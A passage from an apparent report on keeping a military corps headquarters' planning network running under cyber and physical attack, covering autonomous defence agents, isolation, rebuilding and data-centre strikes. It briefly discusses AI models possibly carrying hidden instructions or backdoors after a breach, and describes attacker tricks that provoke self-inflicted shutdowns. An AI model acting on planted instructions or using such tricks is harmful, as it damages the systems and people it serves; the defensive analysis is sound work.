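5. **Learning.** It records what it did, what it saw and how well that served its goals.

Theron and colleagues give an example of the last function. The agent checks the file system, finds an unexpected file, deletes it and confirms that it has gone. If the agent stopped there, it would count the response as a success. Instead, it then sees traffic to the enemy's command server and records a reward of 0.09, presumably low because the intruder is still there.

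The design lets the agent avoid harming friendly systems by calling a human supervisor, switching to a fail-safe mode, moving to another machine or, as a last resort, destroying itself. But it can't call a supervisor when the link is down, which is the situation that justifies having the agent. An agent at a cut-off command post would therefore need narrow limits set in advance. For example, it might be allowed to quarantine any single application except the screen that releases orders. In 2018 the group planned a prototype by 2019 and thought an effective agent might take about ten years.

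Much of the testing since then has taken place in simulated contests, the best known of which are the CAGE challenges, begun in 2021 by defence researchers from the Five Eyes countries. Entrants submit an agent that defends a small simulated network, turn by turn, against scripted attackers. In the second challenge, the defender lost 0.1 points a turn for each ordinary computer and 1 point a turn for each server on which the attacker had administrator rights. It lost 10 points whenever the attacker disrupted the key operational server. The defender also lost 1 point each time it wiped and restored a machine, because this interrupts the people using it, so an agent that constantly restored every machine would do badly.

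Agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, have done well under such rules. In 2022 Myles Foley and colleagues reported that their agent could reliably defend a simulated network of 13 computers against two attackers, one that knew the layout and one that had to explore it. The agent had learned a separate strategy for each attacker, and a controller chose which strategy to use.

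Real networks differ from simulated ones in important ways. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes simulated networks, which are programs with a fixed set of states, from emulated ones, which run on real virtual machines, and describes attempts to narrow the "reality gap" by training agents in simulation and testing them on something closer to real equipment. Restoring a server takes one turn in a simulation, but in the corps it might take an hour or fail. The corps also has 400 users, allies who come and go, and sensors that are wrong most of the time, so an agent that acted on every reading could damage the network it defends. The attackers in the contest followed scripts, and trained agents can fail when attackers change tactics.

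Vyas and colleagues argue that today's hard-coded automation cannot keep up with modern attacks, and they may be right. But a commander can read a fixed rule beforehand and know roughly what it will do during an operation. Until someone publishes results for trained agents on a large, live network, it seems sensible to let the agents recommend responses and use fixed rules to limit what software may do on its own.

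### Outages the attacker provokes

An attacker who knows the rules can make the corps shut itself down. Many sign-in systems lock an account after a few wrong passwords. If the limit is five, a script that makes 2,000 wrong guesses can lock out all 400 users without getting into a single account. The corps can avoid this by ignoring guesses from devices without an Army certificate, and by slowing repeated guesses instead of locking the account.

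Intruders can exploit quarantine in a similar way. An intruder on the weather server might copy a well-known virus into a folder that the fuel calculator reads. The virus does nothing, but a scanner detects it and quarantines the calculator. The alarm correctly indicates an intruder in the network but gives the wrong location, so the corps loses a healthy application and leaves the weather server running.

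One remedy is to let the software quarantine only a few applications an hour, for example three, after which an officer has to approve each one. However, an attacker could use up this allowance with false alarms and then attack the real target. The most important systems therefore need a separate allowance and preferably a milder response. For instance, making the bridge database read-only stops anyone from changing a load limit but lets planners keep consulting the database.

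Software should not be allowed to quarantine certain combinations of systems on its own. If the assistant is already down, for example, the route optimiser should not be quarantined automatically, because the staff would then have to do both jobs by hand. Each automatic quarantine also needs a timer that alerts an officer well before the corps reaches the longest it can do without that system, which is only 2 hours for enemy reports. The timer should not release the application by itself, since an intruder could wait for it to run out.

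### Colonial Pipeline's precaution

The best-known self-inflicted outage happened in 2021 at Colonial Pipeline, which carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 05:00 on 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on an office computer. The chief executive, Joseph Blount, later told the US Senate that a supervisor ordered a halt and that the company had shut down all 5,500 miles of pipeline by 06:10. The company feared that the ransomware would spread to the computers that control the pumps and valves, but investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached them. By the time the company restarted the line on 12 May, thousands of filling stations had run out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks.

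Colonial decided in just over an hour, but it had taken eight days to detect the intrusion. The attackers got in on 29 April with the password to an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity.

The shutdown may still have been the right choice given what the company knew that morning. If wrecked controls would have cost five times as much as the shutdown, the quarantine rule gives a threshold of one in six, and a company that had just found a ransom note could reasonably have put the danger higher than that. A cheaper response would have been to cut the connections between the office and control networks and keep pumping. But a company can do this only if it has established before an attack that it can trust the boundary between the networks and run the pipeline without its office computers.

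A corps faces the same problem with its data layer. If nobody has checked whether the route optimiser can run for a few hours on a saved copy of the data, a cautious officer will shut down the optimiser along with the data layer. The figure of 12 planning-hours in the example applies only if somebody has already done this check.

### Patching in a hurry

Installing a fix can also bring down a network. On 17 November 2026, the NSA's internal network for classified communication went down during what the agency called "routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on fixes for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. He said some systems did "not come back up" afterwards (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages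 are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*).

The network was running again the next day, but the agency staggered its employees' arrival because signing in put the most strain on the system. A source quoted in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) insisted that classified work had gone on unimpeded. By 20 November the network appeared to be fixed, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

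Several other large networks failed in the same week. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, and Apple blamed an internal update. A fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network grounded US flights for more than four hours. The government and the companies said there was no sign of an attack.

AI adds to the pressure to patch quickly. Otto reports that hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days of the PHP fixes on 21 October, though most did not work. Google counted 22 flaws in August that attackers had exploited before the vendor knew of them, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025. Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them. Former security officials warn that hasty fixes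 can cause downtime, according to DiMolfetta's *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (2026).

However, the November cases are not clear evidence against speed. The NSA's network failed almost four weeks after the PHP fixes came out, and Microsoft's defect had gone unnoticed for months. Waiting does not make a fix safe unless somebody tests it in the meantime.

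The corps can test a fix on one of its three computing sites for a full six-hour planning cycle before installing it on the others. Suppose the fix has a 3% chance of breaking any system that receives it, and losing all three sites at once would lose 60 planning-hours. Installing it everywhere immediately then has an expected loss of 1.8 planning-hours. If the corps tests the fix on one site first and that site fails, the other two can take over with little lost time, but they stay exposed to the flaw for six hours, and a breach would lose 100 planning-hours. The two risks are equal when the chance of an attack through the flaw is 0.3% an hour. The corps should start with one site if the chance is lower than that, but patch everything at once and have the manual kit ready if it is higher, for example when attackers are already using the flaw against other headquarters.

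Whichever it chooses, it should keep the previous version so it can go back, and stagger sign-ins. If the sign-in service can handle ten people a minute after a restart, 400 users will need 40 minutes. If the 20 planners working on the crossing go first, they can be back in two minutes.

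## Disconnecting, working in isolation and rebuilding

Quarantining one application or testing a fix at one site makes sense while the staff can trust most of the network. If an intruder keeps coming back, or the attack arrives over links the corps does not control, the staff may have to disconnect their vital systems, keep planning without outside help, and rebuild whatever the intruder has touched. Governments have recently written detailed advice on this for operators of power, water and transport systems, called CI Fortify (CI stands for critical infrastructure).

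### Three versions of CI Fortify

In October 2025, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) asked operators to be able to cut vital systems off from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering the essential service. It also asked them to be able to rebuild those systems completely, and they have to prove that they can.

CISA began its own version in May 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA tells operators to assume that in a conflict their telephone, internet and supplier connections will be unreliable and attackers will already have some access to the control network. It asks operators to be able to run safely in isolation "for weeks to months" and has started pilot assessments of a few of them. The advice is not binding, but lawyers expect regulators and courts to hold operators to it after an incident, according to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's "CI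 Fortify" Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). On 28 July the two agencies, the FBI and other partners issued joint technical advice on isolation, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) hosts.

CISA's planning assumption is that outside links are unreliable and an intruder is already inside the network. Operators must therefore be able to run without those links, whether or not they choose to disconnect. Disconnecting only stops the intruder from sending new commands. Malicious software can still act on a timer, and an AI agent inside the network might carry on without instructions, so the Australian agency pairs isolation with rebuilding. CISA's assumption suits a corps at war because the enemy will jam its links and has had years to break in.

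The joint advice sets out six steps:

1. Identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the essential service.
2. Identify the customers who depend on it most, such as military bases and hospitals, and set a delivery target for them in megawatts or gallons a day.
3. Group systems that are equally important and equally exposed to attack.
4. Map every connection to the vital systems, including vendors' remote access, cloud services and links to other utilities, and mark where to cut each one.
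5. Build the points of separation and isolation.
6. Write a plan for using them, test it, and keep a copy on paper.

The corps completed most of the first two steps when it chose its vital functions. Its critical customers are the brigades, and its target is one usable plan every 24 hours.

Step 5 depends on the distinction between separation and isolation. Two networks are physically separate if they share no active equipment, such as switches, servers or storage. A network can be isolated if its owner can disconnect it and keep it running. The corps's bridge database may have its own server but share a switch, a storage unit and the sign-in service with the program that books meeting rooms. The staff have to separate that program's zone from the vital one before they can isolate either, because if they only cut the cable between the zones, the database could lose its storage and stop.

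Settings on shared switches can also keep traffic apart, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre rates such controls as minimally effective and accepts them only as a temporary measure. An intruder with administrator rights can change these settings remotely but cannot reconnect an unplugged cable. Soldiers on site can still reconnect one for convenience, so the Centre also advises operators to keep checking that no route has reopened.

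### Five stages for a headquarters

Disconnecting everything at the first alarm would cause the disruption the enemy wants. The joint advice therefore includes a graduated plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company, with the trigger for each stage defined in advance. The company first stops remote workers from reaching its control systems, then stops access from office computers on site. Next it cuts all links between the office and control networks, then the less important links to other control networks. Finally, it isolates its vital systems completely.

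The table adapts the plan to the corps. The triggers are illustrative.

| Stage | What the corps cuts | Trigger | What planning loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for contractors and staff outside the headquarters | A partner reports an intruder at one of the corps's software vendors | Quick repairs, since an engineer has to travel |
| 2 | Administrators' access from ordinary desks; they must use dedicated machines beside the servers | The corps finds traces of that intruder in its own logs | Speed in correcting settings and data |
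| 3 | Links to the internet, the commercial cloud and office software | An intruder controls an application that feeds the data layer | Outside forecasts, map updates, and any AI model that runs in a supplier's cloud |
| 4 | Lower-priority links to allies and neighbouring headquarters | False data or hostile traffic arrives over one of them | Some enemy reports and the positions of neighbouring forces |
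| 5 | Every remaining data link, including those to the brigades | An intruder reaches the sign-in service, the bridge database or the screen that releases orders | All automatic feeds; orders go by voice radio and courier |

Stages 1 and 2 cost so little that the head of network defence can order them on a warning alone. Stage 5 needs the commander, who should know how fast the picture will go stale. Suppose the corps cuts everything at midnight, just before each feed's next update. The limits in its dependency table then become a timetable:

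| Feed | First affected at stage | Oldest usable data | Staff must start collecting it by hand at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy reports | 4 | 3 hours | 02:00 |
| Own positions | 5 | 4 hours | 03:00 |
| Weather | 3 | 12 hours | 05:00 |
| Roads and bridges | 3 | 24 hours | 06:00 |
| Stocks | 5 | 24 hours | 14:00 |

Collecting the data by voice takes a lot of radio time. Suppose each of 40 units needs one minute to give its position, one minute to report the enemy and six minutes to read out its stocks. Keeping positions less than four hours old takes six rounds of calls a day, keeping enemy reports less than three hours old takes eight, and stocks take one. That comes to 240 + 320 + 240 = 800 minutes, or more than 13 hours of talking a day, for a headquarters that keeps quiet to hide from drones. Having units call only when something changes would save most of that time, but headquarters could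 not then tell whether a silent unit had nothing new to report or had been destroyed.

The three-month target is a poor fit for a corps at stage 5. The Australian agency does not explain why it chose three months, and no operator appears to have published a trial that long. The Army's largest NGC2 trial, in July 2026, was much shorter, even with the network connected. The division commander expected to fight for nine continuous days, according to Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026). A corps might reasonably aim to hold stages 1 and 2 for months, stage 3 for weeks and stage 5 for two or three days.

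### What the AI planner needs on site

From stage 3 onwards, the planning software works only if everything it depends on is inside the headquarters. The mobile computing site is the obvious place for this local kit, and the assistant's model weights are the largest item. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If engineers round each number to half a byte, the file shrinks to 35 gigabytes and fits on a single large AI processor, with room for the reports the model has to read. The smaller version may make more mistakes, so staff should practise with the version they would use when cut off rather than assume it matches the one in the cloud.

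The processors need power and cooling that the site can supply by itself. The joint advice adds that nobody should be able to control backup batteries and generators from a less important network. The software may also fail to start offline, because some programs check their licence with the vendor over the internet. Crowell & Moring point out that CISA wants operators to find any recovery procedure that relies on a licence server, and wants vendors to remove such obstacles.

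Maps take up more storage than expected. The corps needs stored maps of its whole area of operations and the ground it might retreat across, including road and bridge limits, because nobody can download a missing sheet at stage 5.

Identity is harder to manage in isolation. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists shared sign-in, address look-up, certificate, time, storage and backup services among the dependencies that undermine isolation. If each tablet's certificate lasts 30 days, a headquarters isolated for three months would lose the use of every tablet in the first month unless it could issue new certificates itself. To do so, it must hold a signing key, and an intruder who stole that key could create trusted devices.

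Clocks can go the longest without outside correction. An ordinary computer clock might gain or lose 20 parts in a million, which is 1.7 seconds a day and about 2.6 minutes in 90 days. Two machines that drift in opposite directions would then be 5.2 minutes apart, enough for a sign-in service that allows a five-minute difference to start refusing people. Having all the machines follow one good local clock prevents this.

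### Ukraine, December 2015

The best-documented case of people taking over from failed automation followed an attack on three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. The US government attributes the attack to Russian state hackers. At about 15:30 on 23 December 2015, operators at one company saw their cursors move by themselves and open circuit breakers. Within half an hour the attackers had struck the other two. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) counts more than 50 substations and about 225,000 customers without power. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) counts at least 27 substations, a figure it describes as probably too low.

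The attackers also tried to prevent repairs. They corrupted the devices that carried commands to the substations, so operators could not close the breakers remotely, even from a clean computer. They erased control-room machines and scheduled the backup power supplies to switch off, as CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* describes. Thousands of fake calls kept one company's call centre out of action for three hours.

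Crews went to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual, and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, which trains security specialists. But more than two months later the companies were still running the substations by hand, because they could not yet control the breakers remotely. That delay is a better argument for planning in months than the one the Australian agency gives.

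US water utilities had a similar experience on a smaller scale in late July 2026, in an attack that officials suspect came from Iran. It hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 states, many of them through devices that should never have been online, according to an industry group's account cited in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026). Most of the utilities kept running by switching to manual control (WaterWorld, *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity*), but some had to tell customers to boil their water (Lyngaas, 2026, *Sweeping cyberattack on water systems in multiple states has officials on edge*).

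In Braham, Minnesota, a town of about 1,700 people, the treatment plant's pump stopped. McLaughlin (2026) writes in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* that workers took manual control of the pump and restored the flow in a couple of hours. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* gives a slightly different account, in which they isolated the system, restored a backup and restarted the plant in 90 minutes. The town's water tower usually holds two days' supply, so restoring the flow was not very urgent.

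A corps headquarters that disconnects can work from its last plan and stored data, but these won't last as long as the water in a utility's tower, because the enemy reports are out of date after three hours. Planning by hand is also harder than restoring power by hand. Utility crews close a breaker at each substation and know it worked when the lights come on. A movement plan has hundreds of parts that have to agree with one another, and the staff may not discover a mistake until two convoys meet on the same road.

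### Whiteboards and fading skill

The closest public evidence of how a headquarters works when disconnected comes from the NGC2 trial in which some soldiers lost access to parts of the system and others kept maps on whiteboards. Axios attributes the lost access to connectivity problems and does not link it to an attack. It says the whiteboards were used because soldiers were still learning to use their tablets.

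The Army's account is more favourable. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reports that nearly 9,000 soldiers from six brigades took part and that connectivity stayed strong under constant interference. Assessors collected data throughout while simulated messages loaded the network, according to the U.S. Army's *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*. Both accounts can be true, because a network can perform well overall while some soldiers lose access. The Army does not appear to have published how many soldiers lost access or for how long. It also has not said whether anybody planned an operation from the whiteboards, so the whiteboards show only that some soldiers wanted a backup.

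They may also be a poor guide to the future, because the soldiers of 2026 learned to fight with maps before they had NGC2, and their successors will not have. If a third of a planning staff leaves each year, only about 30% of the planners at a headquarters three years after the software arrives will have worked there without it. The Ukrainian crews could recover by hand because manual operation was still a routine part of their job. SANS warned at the time that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to do so.

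Nobody seems to have measured how fast a military staff loses its planning skill once AI does the drafting. CISA has warned plant operators about this kind of loss, and staff officers are probably at risk too. The corps can at least work out how a loss of skill would shorten the time it can wait for a repair. The staff can wait 6 hours only if they can write a manual plan in 10. If lack of practice stretches the writing to 14 hours, they can wait only 2. At 16 hours they have to start as soon as the network fails, and if the writing takes any longer they will miss the deadline.

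The time staff take to write a plan by hand is therefore the figure to track. Writing and timing one full manual plan a month would probably keep it near 10 hours, and would show the commander if it was rising. It would also show whether the headquarters still has enough people. Software that saves staff hours gives budget offices a reason to cut staff, and practice will not make up for losing half of the planners.

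### Rebuilding from clean copies

Isolation gives the corps time to rebuild. According to the Australian Cyber Security Centre, it will have to do so if malware was already dormant in the network before it was disconnected, if the isolation is incomplete, if defenders doubt that they have removed every intruder, or if the usual backups are missing or compromised. Operators should therefore keep tested copies of firmware, configurations and procedures offline, and store spare equipment where crews can get it quickly. Recovery also has to work while the operator is still cut off, as TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* stresses, so a procedure that begins by downloading an installer will fail.

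After a total blackout, power engineers perform a "black start" by bringing up one generator that needs no outside power and using it to start the others. SANS and E-ISAC call rebuilding computers from bare machines in the same way a "cyber blackstart". They also suggest restoring small "operational islands" that can work alone before joining them up. For the corps, the first island should be the mobile site, rebuilt in an order that follows the dependencies. The hours are illustrative.

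| Order | What the staff rebuild | Hours | Reason for its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switches and servers, with fresh firmware | 4 | Everything else runs on them |
| 2 | Clock and sign-in service, with new passwords and keys | 3 | Every tool needs both |
| 3 | Log store | 1 | It records what happens from then on |
| 4 | Data layer | 6 | The tools have nothing to work on without it |
| 5 | Screen that releases orders | 1 | The staff can send plans they wrote by hand |
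| 6 | Route optimiser | 2 | Working out routes by hand is slow |
| 7 | Language-model assistant | 3 | Officers can most easily do its work themselves |

The total is 20 hours, which would just meet the 24-hour floor if nothing went wrong. Because something will go wrong, the planners should start a manual plan when the technicians start rebuilding. Afterwards the corps reconnects its outside links one at a time, in the reverse of the order it cut them, and pauses after each to watch for the intruder.

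The hard part of rebuilding is deciding which backups to trust. A backup made after the break-in may restore the intruder's access along with the data. In the river-crossing story, the intruder got in 20 days before the crossing, so a backup made two weeks before the crossing is suspect. The attackers in the Ukrainian case may have had access for 575 days, and a backup from before an intrusion that long may be too old to use.

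When rebuilding a system, technicians should handle software, slow-changing data and fast-changing data differently. Software does not need to be recent, so they can reinstall it from the original media and compare its hashes with a printed list. They also have to fix the weakness the intruder used, or someone could get in the same way again.

Bridge limits and road data change slowly, so the staff can compare the latest version with the last copy that is certainly older than the break-in. Suppose 60 of 2,000 bridge records differ, and the engineers can explain 57 of the changes. That leaves three bridges to inspect. A random check of 100 records would have only a 14% chance of including any of those three. The comparison shows every change since the old copy, but it can miss earlier tampering if the break-in happened before the staff think it did. They should therefore also inspect every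 bridge the next plan will use.

Reports on positions, stocks and the enemy go out of date within a day at most, so there is no point in restoring them. The units send new ones by radio.

AI models fall between these categories, and the Australian agency's list of things to copy does not mention them. Technicians can check the original weights against the supplier's signature. They should delete any version that the corps fine-tuned on its own reports after the break-in, since the intruder may have written some of those reports. They should also delete the assistant's saved notes and its document search index, since both can preserve a hidden instruction. They can then rebuild the index from checked documents, ask the model a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with those recorded earlier. This comparison will reveal a wrong setting or a damaged file, but probably not a backdoor.

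None of this proves that the restored system is clean, so the commander has to decide on incomplete evidence. A sensible rule is to require more checking before relying on a tool again if its mistakes could do more harm. For the first day, the assistant might summarise reports while officers continue to read the originals, and a planner might check the route optimiser's proposals on a paper map. The screen used to release orders has to work correctly from the first minute, so two people should verify its installation before anyone uses it.

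### The price of isolation

According to the joint advice, isolation has three drawbacks. Isolated systems miss security patches, outside specialists can no longer monitor them, and staff have to carry data in and out on removable drives, which can be infected. The machine that scans those drives may also lack current updates.

Missed patches matter less while no outsider can reach the system, but they help an intruder who is already inside, and the system needs all of them at once when it reconnects. For August 2026, Google counted 22 flaws that attackers had exploited before the vendor knew about them. At that rate there would be 66 in three months, though any one headquarters runs only a fraction of the affected software. The remedy is to install the missing patches before reopening a link.

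One-way links meet much of the remaining need to exchange data. A data diode pointing inwards can bring in forecasts, warnings and signed updates, and another pointing outwards can send logs to analysts elsewhere. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised operators to use diodes for monitoring because "read only" access enforced by software permissions is not enough. Diodes would also replace most of the removable drives. For the rest, a clerk can check each file by having the sender read its hash, usually 64 characters, over voice radio.

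But an inward diode can still carry in a malicious file, and an outward one can leak secrets in the logs it sends. Many programs also wait for a reply that a diode cannot deliver, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that a badly installed diode can harm operations. Orders also need a return path, because the corps's floor requires 95% of units to acknowledge theirs.

The most serious objection to disconnecting is that a command network exists to connect people. A power station still makes electricity after it disconnects, but a headquarters cut off from its brigades can command them only by voice and courier. The joint advice makes an allowance for operators who have widely spread sites and depend on other companies' lines. They should treat every such line as hostile and encrypt everything that crosses it, using a dedicated device that accepts no other traffic. CISA (2026) still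 considers physical isolation the most "risk-effective" choice.

Encryption works well on a corps's satellite and radio links because it stops the company that owns the satellite, or anyone who has hacked that company, from reading orders or inserting false ones. It does not stop jamming or an intruder on a brigade's own tablet, because the intruder's traffic enters the encrypted channel like everyone else's.

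A corps would probably do best to isolate a small core and leave the rest connected. The core would hold the sign-in service, the bridge database, the route optimiser and the screen that releases orders, all on dedicated equipment. Forecasts and reports on the enemy would enter it through diodes, and orders and acknowledgements would pass through one encrypted channel carrying only short, fixed-format messages. If that channel fails or comes under suspicion, an officer can pull one cable and read the orders out by radio. The core would have to be built before the war, at some expense, and planners would find it less convenient than a single shared data layer. NGC2's designers have so far been moving towards putting everything in one place.

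## Surviving the loss of data centres and communication links

If a missile wrecks a headquarters' servers or an attacker ruins its satellite modems, the staff cannot simply reconnect them, as they could after disconnecting the network themselves. They have only the other sites and links they set up beforehand, and their software may not run on those.

### From nuclear attack to computer intrusion

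In 1964 Paul Baran, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, published *On Distributed Communications*, a study for the US Air Force of how to build a network that would still work after a nuclear attack. At the time, telephone companies routed long-distance calls through a small number of switching centres, so an enemy who destroyed the centres would also cut off stations that the bombs had missed. Baran proposed a mesh in which every station connects to several neighbours. Computers at the stations would pass messages along in short blocks, each by whatever route was still open. Engineers now call this packet switching, and the internet uses it.

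Baran measured survival by the share of stations that survive an attack and can still reach the largest group of other surviving stations. An undamaged station with no working link therefore counts as lost. In his simulations, networks with three or four times the minimum number of links stayed connected even under heavy attack, and adding more links improved survival only slightly.

Ellison, Fisher and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University extended the idea to computer intrusions in *Survivable Network Systems* (1997). They said a survivable system needs three properties. Resistance means keeping attackers out. Recognition means noticing an attack and working out how much damage it has done. Recovery means keeping essential services going during the attack and restoring the rest afterwards. In their view, the mission has to survive the loss of any single component.

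Even after a missile strike, it can be hard to recognise that a data centre has been destroyed, because a distant computer also receives no reply from a working data centre whose link has failed.

### Six measures and their weak points

The table applies the usual measures to the fictional corps. The "edge" is computing equipment close to the people who use it.

| Measure | In the corps | Weak point |
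|---|---|---|
| Spare capacity | Each site keeps room for some of another site's work | The same strike may destroy the spare |
| Dispersal | The three computing sites are far apart | More sites to guard, and copies of the data that can disagree |
| Diversity | Satellite, cable and radio links from different suppliers | More kinds of equipment to learn, patch and stock |
| Mobility | One site travels on trucks | It is off during each move |
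| Hardening | Servers in a cellar, the generator behind earth walls | Antennas and cooling units stay exposed |
| Smaller models at the edge | A reduced assistant runs on the mobile site's own processors | More mistakes, and fewer users at once |

Moving a site to protect it does little good without spare capacity. Suppose a site has an 80% chance of surviving an operation if it stays put and a 95% chance if it moves every 12 hours. If each move takes 2 of those 12 hours, the chance that the site is intact and working at any given moment is 0.95 × 10/12, or about 79%, so the corps gains only if another site takes over during the moves.

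### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the war between Iran and the US and Israel began, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called this the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*.

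Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three availability zones, which have separate power, cooling and networks so that customers can survive the loss of one. The UAE region lost two of its three zones at once, and the Bahrain region lost one. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the fire-suppression systems damaged equipment.

According to TechTarget, nearly 60 Amazon services went down, including rented computers, file storage and databases. Customers that reported disruption included three large Emirati banks and Careem, a delivery and ride-hailing company. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) describes the effects as regional and global. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) calls them localised and limited compared with earlier software faults that disrupted Amazon's services worldwide.

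Chan reports that Amazon places all the zones in a region within 100 kilometres of each other so that data can pass between them with very little delay. That distance is enough to protect against a fire or a power cut, but Iran's drones can fly much further. The guards, fences and cameras at the sites were there to stop people on the ground. An attacker doesn't need to hit the servers, because the cooling units and diesel generators outside are exposed. In *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, Kahn (2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data centre "fully offline".

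During a truce that spring, Amazon expected repairs to its damaged Middle East data centres to take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*. In July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (2026) reports that service seemed unaffected because Amazon had long since moved its customers elsewhere.

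In mid-September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of the UAE zones. It also could not restore data held only in Bahrain, where the damage exceeded what services spread over several zones can withstand (InfoQ, *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones*, 2026). Most customers had restarted in other regions from backups or from data they could still copy (Haranas, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, 2026). A customer with one copy in the worst-hit UAE zone and its only backup in Bahrain would presumably have lost both.

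Amazon is replacing the equipment but has given no completion date. The fictional corps can wait 6 hours for a repair, so its staff should treat a bombed data centre as gone for the rest of the campaign.

### Iran's reason, and US military use of the sites

Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran targeted the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who claimed the strikes, said they attacked Amazon because it supports the US military. Amazon declined to comment on the claim.

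The US military uses Amazon's cloud for some of its work, which Kahn reports includes running Anthropic's model Claude for some intelligence functions. This does not show that the military used the three damaged sites. DefenseScoop asked whether the sites held US government or military work, and its article *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* reports that an Amazon spokesperson did not answer directly and the Pentagon did not immediately respond. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor who runs a technology company, said that Amazon keeps classified and sensitive government work in the United States, though the sites could have held contractors' data or other non-operational data. He is well informed but does not speak for Amazon or the Pentagon.

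No public evidence shows that the strikes interrupted a US command system, but no official statement rules it out. The harm to civilians is much better documented. Bahrain had moved about 85% of its government's data into Amazon's data centres there. Spreading military work across commercial data centres makes it easier to hide, but also gives an enemy a reason to bomb buildings that banks and ministries depend on.

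### What Amazon and the armed forces did

Amazon responded mainly by moving its customers out. It does not appear to have announced any change in how far apart it builds its zones. The UAE is considering underground data centres, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, suggested that data centres in the region might need missile defence. That would protect very few sites, since interceptors are expensive and armed forces need them for their own bases.

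In June 2026 Amazon and Anduril showed Menace-I, a rugged mobile data centre that runs Amazon's cloud software where communication links are poor or absent (DefenseScoop, 2026). An Anduril executive told The Washington Times (2026) that such units could replace some of what the Iranian strikes destroyed, and that rebuilding in the field had proved too hard. He was promoting his company's product, but Amazon has gone six months without a recovery date, which supports his claim about rebuilding.

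The US Army's most important step was to copy network and command services from the Middle East to Europe before the Iran war. Iran's attacks on network equipment during the earlier 12-day war of 2025 had led the Army to identify the sites its Middle East headquarters could not do without. These included a data centre that supplies most of the region's network and security services, and a hub for satellite links. The copy included cloud services, bandwidth allocations and the rights to change settings. Staff from the Middle East moved to Europe to run it, so that staff already there would not have to. This account comes from Maj. Gen. Jacqueline McPhail, who commands the Army's networks, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Before Iran war, Army NETCOM transferred network and C2 services between theaters* (2026).

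Iran hit two satellite terminals at a US naval base in Bahrain early in the war. The Army declined to say whether it used the European copy, so outsiders can't tell how well it would have worked. The copy was hard to make because each region had built its network differently, and McPhail said the Army had nearly 70 separate networks to unify. She is now applying the lessons to Europe and the Pacific. A common design will make networks easier to copy, but one flaw in it will expose them all.

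The Pentagon also wants its next cloud contract to include companies beyond the four largest providers, according to Wakeman (2026) in *Pentagon to solicit entrants for next giant cloud-service contract vehicle*, though nothing links this to the strikes. More suppliers would help only if they are separate from one another. The four behind the breached Cloud One platform power a single system, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026).

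### More sites, or software that can run on one

Suppose each of the corps's three computing sites has a 0.8 chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others. If the planning software needs two sites, it survives with probability:

exactly two survive + all three survive = 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896

If one site is enough, it fails only when all three are lost:

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992

Sites in one area also share dangers, such as a mass drone attack or the loss of a power grid. The last column adds a 10% chance of an event that destroys every site in the area at once.

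| Arrangement | Independent losses only | With the 10% shared danger |
|---|---|---|
| Three sites, two needed | 0.896 | 0.81 |
| Four sites, two needed | 0.973 | 0.88 |
| Three sites, one enough | 0.992 | 0.89 |
| Four sites, one enough | 0.998 | 0.90 |
| Four sites, one enough, the fourth in another area | 0.998 | 0.98 |

Rewriting the software to run on one site helps more than buying a fourth site, in both columns. If the shared event destroys the three local sites, a fourth site in another area can carry on only if the software can run on one site. If the software needs two sites, moving the fourth one to another area leaves the result at 0.88.

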